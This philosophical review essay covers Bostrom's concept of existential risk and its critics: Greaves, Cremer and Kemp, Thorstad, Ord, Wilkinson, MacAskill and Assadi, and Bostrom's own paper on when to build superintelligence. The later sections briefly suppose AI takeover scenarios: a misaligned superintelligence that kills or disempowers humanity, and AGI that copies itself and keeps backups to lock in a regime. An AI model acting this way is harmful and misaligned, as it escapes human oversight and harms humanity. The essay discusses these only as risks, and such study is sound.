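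She prefers to define the catastrophe by what is lost in expectation, but this raises the question of which probabilities to use. In one of her cases, a dictatorship is already impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows. When everyone else finds out, their expectations collapse, yet the discovery hasn't made anything worse. Greaves therefore asks what an event would cause, and ignores what it would merely reveal. Her preferred definition counts an event C as an existential catastrophe if

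E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future before the event, E_C(V) is what it would be if C happened, and E_X(V) is what it would be if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. The fraction α sets how large the loss has to be. Greaves thinks either 90 or 50 per cent would be reasonable. An event counts as a catastrophe if it would lower the expected value of the future by nearly as much as immediate extinction would, or by more. This definition only makes sense if extinction would be very bad.

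Greaves then argues that "potential", properly understood, means expected value. If it meant the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape would leave it intact, because the best future would still be possible. If it meant the value we could expect provided humanity acted as well as it could from now on, it would leave out the mistakes that make some futures dangerous. That leaves expected value, though she admits that her argument isn't conclusive.

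One of Greaves's examples suggests a reason for Bostrom's insistence on permanence. In it, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but the episode would be over by 2200. She proposes adding a condition of permanence if we want to exclude such cases, which are not what people worry about in practice.

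### Use by governments and researchers

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) gave policymakers the 2013 definition almost word for word. The Finnish foreign ministry funded the report, and the Future of Humanity Institute hosted it on its website. The report cites Bostrom's paper for the definition and adapts his grid of risks. The new grid has only three levels of scope (personal, local and global), so it omits the time dimension that Bostrom had added to separate existential risks from ageing.

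The report recommends three proposals from more than a hundred that came out of workshops in Oxford and Helsinki: international rules for research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and more diplomatic attention to existential risk, perhaps including a UN office for reducing it. It repeats Bostrom's argument that even a tiny chance of preventing such a catastrophe has enormous expected value, but warns against overconfidence in this reasoning. It also appeals to fairness between generations, which governments already accept when they plan for nuclear waste hundreds of thousands of years ahead. The report shows that Bostrom's ideas reached diplomats, but it isn't independent support for them, since Cotton-Barratt was one of its six authors.

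The United States wrote the term "existential risk" into law on 23 December 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of that year's defence authorisation act. The US Code, as published on govinfo, defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This covers only the first half of Bostrom's definition. A permanent world tyranny or a collapse without recovery would count only if it led to extinction. Either could still count as a "global catastrophic risk", which the Act defines separately as one that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The Act requires a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years, according to govinfo.

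RAND (2024), a research organisation, carried out the first assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, covering AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND takes its account of Bostrom's ideas from the 2002 paper and does not treat the legal definition as final. It notes that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people are left, and that people disagree about whether uploaded minds would be a continuation of humanity. It therefore considers well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths. RAND also quotes a UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction paper that defines existential risk as extinction or "the irreversible end of development". This is close to Bostrom's definition, but the similarity alone doesn't show that it came from his work.

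*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that the 2002 and 2013 papers had a combined 1,046 citations on Google Scholar in May 2021. A rival framework from 2018, which analyses people's vulnerability and exposure to hazards, had 24. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the rival framework had been out for only three years.

The growth of the field is not a good measure of how many people adopted Bostrom's definition. Jehn and colleagues count the 2013 paper among the field's foundational texts, but they identify the 2002 paper, the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* and *The Precipice* as the most prominent works. In their cluster of work on pandemics, most authors use "existential risk" loosely to mean a serious danger. In the climate cluster, only two documents discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be. One describes it as a threat to the survival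 and basic needs of anyone from a single person to all humanity, and the other defines it by degrees of warming.

Authors who cite the 2013 definition may use only part of it. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, gives the definition in full but says it will discuss only existential risks that relate to extinction.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

The most extensive attack on the framework came from inside the field, in a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer wrote in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, that they lost friends and collaborators in disputes over whether to publish the paper and whether doing so would cost them funding.

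They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now). They describe it as an ideal type, so they draw on several of Bostrom's papers and on Ord's book without suggesting that every author accepts all of it.

Cremer and Kemp argue first that few people hold these values. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be a smaller group still. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual view isn't necessarily wrong, but they think it reckless for a small and unrepresentative group to base decisions about everyone's future on such a view. They doubt that many people would put a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological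 progress in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Bostrom does put them in the same category, but he never says they would be equally bad. He also accepts in 2013 that moral theories differ on how much priority existential risk should get. His case doesn't require transhumanism, only that the future could contain much more value than the present and that we have a strong duty to protect it. But Cremer and Kemp are right that many moral theories can give us reasons to prevent extinction without implying that the far future should come before almost everything else.

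They object that nobody has said how much potential must be lost, or how likely the loss must be to be permanent, before a risk counts as existential. Greaves's choice between 50 and 90 per cent makes this vagueness explicit but doesn't remove it. They also find Ord's plan circular. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what to do with its potential, but they argue that we can't tell whether our potential is safe until we know what it is. This is a serious problem for deciding which stable societies are dystopias, though less of one for extinction, which would rule out nearly every future that anyone wants. Bostrom had admitted in 2013 that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. His advice to keep our options open faces the same difficulty, because protecting some options may close off others.

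Cremer and Kemp also think the line between existential risks and other global catastrophes is arbitrary. Economists struggle to forecast growth a year ahead, they argue, so we can hardly tell which disasters humanity would recover from. Cremer and Kemp would rather study how hazards combine with weaknesses in society and with people's responses. A moderate volcanic eruption could never kill everyone directly, but it might do enormous damage if it hit critical infrastructure. This objection weakens any confident ranking that puts "direct" threats such as AI far above "indirect" ones such as climate change. Bostrom's argument, however, depends on the difference between disasters humanity recovers from and those it doesn't, and the objection leaves that difference intact.

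### Dangerous remedies

Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge is that the framework could justify the kind of disaster it warns about. Their main example is Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which appeared in *Global Policy* in 2019 and develops the 2013 paper's image of drawing inventions from an urn. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and global governance. Bostrom describes four kinds of danger:

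- weapons of mass destruction that almost anyone can make;
- technology that lets a state destroy its enemies without fear of retaliation;
- many individually minor harms that add up to a catastrophe;
- experiments that go disastrously wrong in a way nobody expected.

For the first kind, he considers what it would take to stop every would-be attacker. Everyone might wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials watching the feeds could send police or drones. The policy summary says that a general defence against such inventions would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some cases the system would have to be in place before the invention exists.

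This describes what protection would require if the hypothesis is true, and Cremer and Kemp accept that some people read the paper as a thought experiment, but they note that Bostrom published it in a policy journal and promoted the idea in a TED talk and a 2021 magazine article. The article told readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes there "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat would find this very useful. Governments have often kept emergency powers long after the emergency, and one study of natural disasters found more deaths where governments had more such powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster.

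Bostrom had already warned in 2013 that both alarm and surveillance could lead to repression. The other extreme measure that Cremer and Kemp criticise, attacking a country to stop it developing a deadly technology, comes from the 2002 paper. They and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether there is a safer alternative. Bostrom thinks halting technological development is hardly realistic, while Cremer and Kemp think bans on particular technologies deserve more attention. They cite the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have held back research. One such ban doesn't show that states would give up something with great commercial and military value, but it does count against the idea that they never can.

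Cremer and Kemp propose four separate fields of study to keep moral assumptions out of estimates of risk. "Extinction ethics" would cover whether and why extinction is bad. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for instance, thinks it would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause people, not because it would prevent future births. In "existential ethics", researchers would compare forms of society and consider which futures are worth having. The other two fields would cover the causes and likelihood of global catastrophes and of human extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2024) kept the proposal when they republished the paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

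This would let a biologist estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone without taking a view on the value of future lives. It works less well for a permanent dictatorship, because choosing to study one as a catastrophe already involves judging which societies are bad. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories would reject. Greaves similarly suggests keeping the concept of existential catastrophe evaluative while studying particular candidates, such as AI that locks in a regime, in more neutral terms.

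Cremer and Kemp differ from her mainly in wanting ordinary citizens to decide which risks are worth taking, through surveys, deliberative assemblies and votes. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions, and that the public is often more cautious than its government, as with the use of nuclear weapons. Such assemblies might well reject a plan for worldwide surveillance. But they would represent only people alive now, and Bostrom argues that existential risk is neglected because most of the people who would benefit from reducing it have not been born.

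## From 2023 to 2026: disputes over the arithmetic and over maxipok

Cremer and Kemp questioned the values behind Bostrom's argument. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts those values for the sake of argument but disputes the calculations. He concludes that reducing existential risk may still be worth far less than Bostrom thought. The journal *Ethics* accepted the working paper for publication.

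### Risk in one century and risk over all of them

Humanity faces existential risk in every century, not just this one. If the chance of catastrophe in each century (the period risk) is r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N centuries (the cumulative risk) is

1 − (1 − r)^N

A risk of 20 per cent a century, for example, comes to 89 per cent over ten centuries.

Bostrom's Earth-bound future lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries, and contains 10¹⁶ lives. He valued a 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk at 10⁸ lives. Thorstad points out that this valuation holds only if the cut is in cumulative risk, because only a cumulative cut gives humanity a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving all ten million centuries. Even that chance requires a constant risk of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per century, or one in 540,000. (The working paper gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, an error that doesn't affect the argument.) Estimates of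 15 to 20 per cent for this century are roughly a hundred thousand times higher. Thorstad also doubts that anything we do now will much affect risk a million centuries from now.

So what is a 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's risk worth if later risk stays the same? Thorstad's related paper *High risk, low reward* supplies a formula. If each century of human life is worth v, and the risk in every later century is r, then lowering this century's risk by f adds fv/r. A billion people living for a hundred years each makes v equal to 10⁹ lives. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the gain by my calculation is

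10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives

which is two million times smaller than Bostrom's figure.

The same model has an awkward result for anyone who thinks existential risk is very high, because higher risk means a shorter expected future to save. At 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would add just one. Pessimists can avoid this result if we are living in a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a few centuries and then, if humanity survives, very low. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is weak.

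His other two corrections are to allow for background risk and for changes in population. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what society would gain by spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1 per cent. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and in their most favourable model each year of life saved cost between 12.5 cents and $5. But people who escape an engineered plague may still die out from something else. Assuming a total risk of 20 per cent a century, Thorstad raises the cost to between $50 and $200. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100, which is below that last range.

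Thorstad notes that standard demographic models give a significant chance that the world's population will fall well below the one billion in Bostrom's estimate.

All of Thorstad's models treat existential catastrophe as extinction. They leave out permanent dictatorships and other catastrophes that people could survive, which make up much of Bostrom's definition. Thorstad suspects that including them would change little, because the value left after such a catastrophe may be small, but he invites readers to take his conclusions as applying only to extinction.

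### If risk falls anyway

Ord replied to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that surviving for a billion years requires an annual risk of about one in a billion. But he said some animals have come close to that, since the nautilus family has lasted about 500 million years. He also argued that people who reduce risk today don't have to bring it down that far themselves. It is enough if there is a small chance, say one in a million, that risk will fall to that level anyway.

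The logic is sound, because saving humanity this century is worth much more if later generations might go on to make themselves safe. But a chance of one in a million is too small to rescue Bostrom's conservative figure. By my calculation, it turns 10¹⁶ future lives into 10¹⁰ in expectation, and a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk is then worth

10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 lives

The same cut in risk would save about 80 of the roughly eight billion people alive today. At those odds, a billion years of possible future adds only slightly more to the case for the cut than the present population does.

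Ord thinks the true chance is much higher than one in a million. If it is one in a hundred, the gain is a million lives. The gain also rises if we assume a larger future. With Bostrom's 10³² biological humans spread across the universe, even a one-in-a-million chance gives 10¹⁸ lives. But then the argument depends on colonising space, which the Earth-bound estimate was meant to avoid.

Ord also defended Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that humanity will last about as long as a typical species. He found it more contentious to assume that risk will stay high. Another commenter asked why, and suspected that this was the main source of the disagreement. It probably is, and neither side has an example of a technological civilisation that became safe or failed to. Ord conceded that much of the expected value in such estimates comes from unlikely but extremely long futures, and that there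 may be good reason not to compare options this way.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives a more combative version of the same reply. The pseudonymous blogger supposes a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would kill us first. Together, these assumptions make reducing existential risk a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10⁵² people. The probability of a huge future would have to shrink as fast as its size grows to cancel this effect, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks nobody can be confident enough that it does.

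This is a good answer to the claim that Thorstad has shown the stakes to be small, but it depends even more on enormous futures than Ord's reply does. One commenter observed that the case for reducing risk now needs extra premises, including that some technology could reduce nearly all other risks to zero. People who don't expect superintelligence may reject that premise, and therefore much of the argument.

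### Does the future have an expected value?

Bentham's Bulldog goes further and suggests that the expected value of reducing existential risk is infinite. A commenter objected that if a tiny chance of infinite value is enough, every other action has infinite expected value too, and we can no longer compare them.

Finite values can cause similar problems. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, a 2026 article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, Wilkinson starts from assumptions behind Bostrom's calculation: that the value of lives adds up regardless of when people live, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value. Wilkinson argues that together these assumptions may imply that no real option is better than any other.

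He illustrates the problem with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the outcome has a value of 2ⁿ/n, which is a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. The chance of stopping on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the terms add up to about 0.69. Other orders can give any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any option that includes even a small chance of playing it.

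We might know that nobody will ever play such a game, so Wilkinson puts more weight on a different argument. Beyond some distant date, we can predict almost nothing specific from our evidence, yet it would be very overconfident to rule out anyone being alive then. He argues that the probabilities we should give to the possible values of that distant future also have no expected value. Abandoning risk neutrality would avoid this problem, but Wilkinson looks for another solution. He finds that several existing extensions of expected value theory fail, and describes a stronger one that may succeed.

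This problem would affect every option equally, so it gives malaria charities no advantage over work on existential risk. Bostrom's Earth-bound calculation avoids it by covering only a billion years. But people who answer Thorstad by pointing to ever larger possible futures can't use that limit, so they need something like Wilkinson's repair.

### The case against maxipok

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi agree that reducing existential risk is important, but they don't think people who care about the long-term future should focus on it alone. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, compare any action x with a baseline action b, in which you waste the time or money you have. The expected value that x adds is

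(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if you do x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if you do x and no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The rest is its "trajectory impact", the gain from improving a future in which catastrophe never happens. The formula sets the value of a future after a catastrophe at zero.

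Maxipok takes account of only the existential impact. To show how this can go wrong, MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5 per cent worse for as long as it lasts. Set the value of a free future at 1. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

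(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Under maxipok, the governments should unite, even though this lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. In this example, uniting would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

Such cases would rarely matter if almost every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Nearly the only way to improve the future would then be to make the good futures more likely and the bad ones less so. Bostrom himself had written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

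Bostrom had also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. They add that great wealth might free people to spend more on moral aims than on themselves, but those aims could be mistaken. People might, for example, fill the cosmos with temples to their favourite god.

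Dichotomy might also hold if there is a limit to how good a future can be and most surviving civilisations would come close to it. The limit would have to be low enough for that, yet high enough that we are not already near it. But there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be, since a world of excruciating suffering seems to get worse without end as it grows. Bad futures could then differ enormously in value, and humanity's continued survival might even have negative expected value.

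The argument MacAskill and Assadi find hardest to dismiss is that the best use of matter and energy might produce vastly more value than almost any other likely use, so a future that missed it would be nearly worthless by comparison. Some people report moments of joy worth years of ordinary life, which supports the claim, but sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the stimulus that causes them. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Even if the claim is true, different groups could divide up the resources of space, and a group that knew how to use them well might control a tenth, half or nearly all of them. The value of the future could then fall anywhere between the extremes.

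### Lock-in and the replies

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still defend maxipok by arguing that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in, in which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent, is at least as likely this century as extinction. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the general abilities of a human, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, keeping backups and checking them for changes in its goals. Or groups could settle different star systems and keep them for good, because interstellar distances favour the defender. A dictator who first took power for only ten years might use that time to secure twenty more, and then use AGI to make the regime permanent.

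They therefore want people to work on any event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. This would include the legal rights of digital minds, the rules for claiming resources in space, and treaties that expire unless governments renew them.

When the two posted a summary, *Against Maxipok*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought they were criticizing a much stricter claim than Bostrom's. The commenter argued that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can't be false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. The version in *Beyond Existential Risk* says that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, an action close to the best overall must also be almost as close to the best at reducing existential risk. The commenter doubted that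 Bostrom would have accepted this in 2013.

The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most kinds of lock-in that predictably move us away from the best futures may leave less than a tenth of the value we could otherwise have had. If so, they would themselves be existential catastrophes, and anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent them. If the world government in the example made the future 95 per cent worse rather than 5 per cent worse, maxipok would give the right answer.

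I think this reply justifies keeping maxipok as a starting point, but not ignoring the quality of the future. MacAskill and Assadi have described a kind of exception that people could recognise in advance, but they haven't shown how common it is. They give no estimate of how much value a typical lock-in would destroy, and the commenter's figure of less than a tenth is an intuition too.

Other readers raised practical doubts. Maxipok may be easier for rival countries to agree on, because they can all oppose the end of the world without choosing a future together. *Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests the complementary aim of preparing the world for a good process of reflection, without yet committing to a particular version of it. This may avoid some of the difficulty of choosing a future together. A reader of the newsletter edition of *Against Maxipok* complained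 that the rule assumes we know how to reduce existential risk, though people disagree about whether to slow AI down or press on.

### Superintelligence and the people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up that choice but judges it by a different standard from the one he used in 2013. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, whereas his 2013 calculation counted preventing someone's birth as a loss like any other.

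Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared our aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that they would have about 1,400 if their risk of dying stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

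(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If the technology extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This comparison leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. When Bostrom adds it, the best delay depends on how quickly safety improves. Suppose the initial chance of disaster is 50 per cent. I calculate from his formula that people should wait about nine years if safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year, and about four years if the cut is 50 per cent a year. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, they should launch at once, because too many would die while waiting. Discounting later years of life, or giving less weight to the thousandth year than to the fiftieth, usually lengthens the wait. Giving priority to people who are badly off shortens it, since the old, the sick and the poor have less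 to lose and can't wait as long.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. He sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

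In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading is fair to Bostrom's advice about the period before AGI, but not to his advice about what to do once AGI exists.

The 2013 standard would lead to very different conclusions. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, each percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive, so removing it would easily justify a delay of a few decades. Thorstad's corrections could shrink that figure a great deal. The two standards also differ on an AI takeover that leaves people alive. By the 2013 standard, this could be an existential catastrophe. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom says that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as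 high as 100 per cent on his assumptions, since it might not kill everyone.

This doesn't mean that Bostrom has withdrawn the earlier argument. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't defend the focus on existing people as the correct view, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. According to a note at the top of the version he posted online, he had also planned to analyse the timing from the impersonal perspective, but set that aside for future work that "might never get done".
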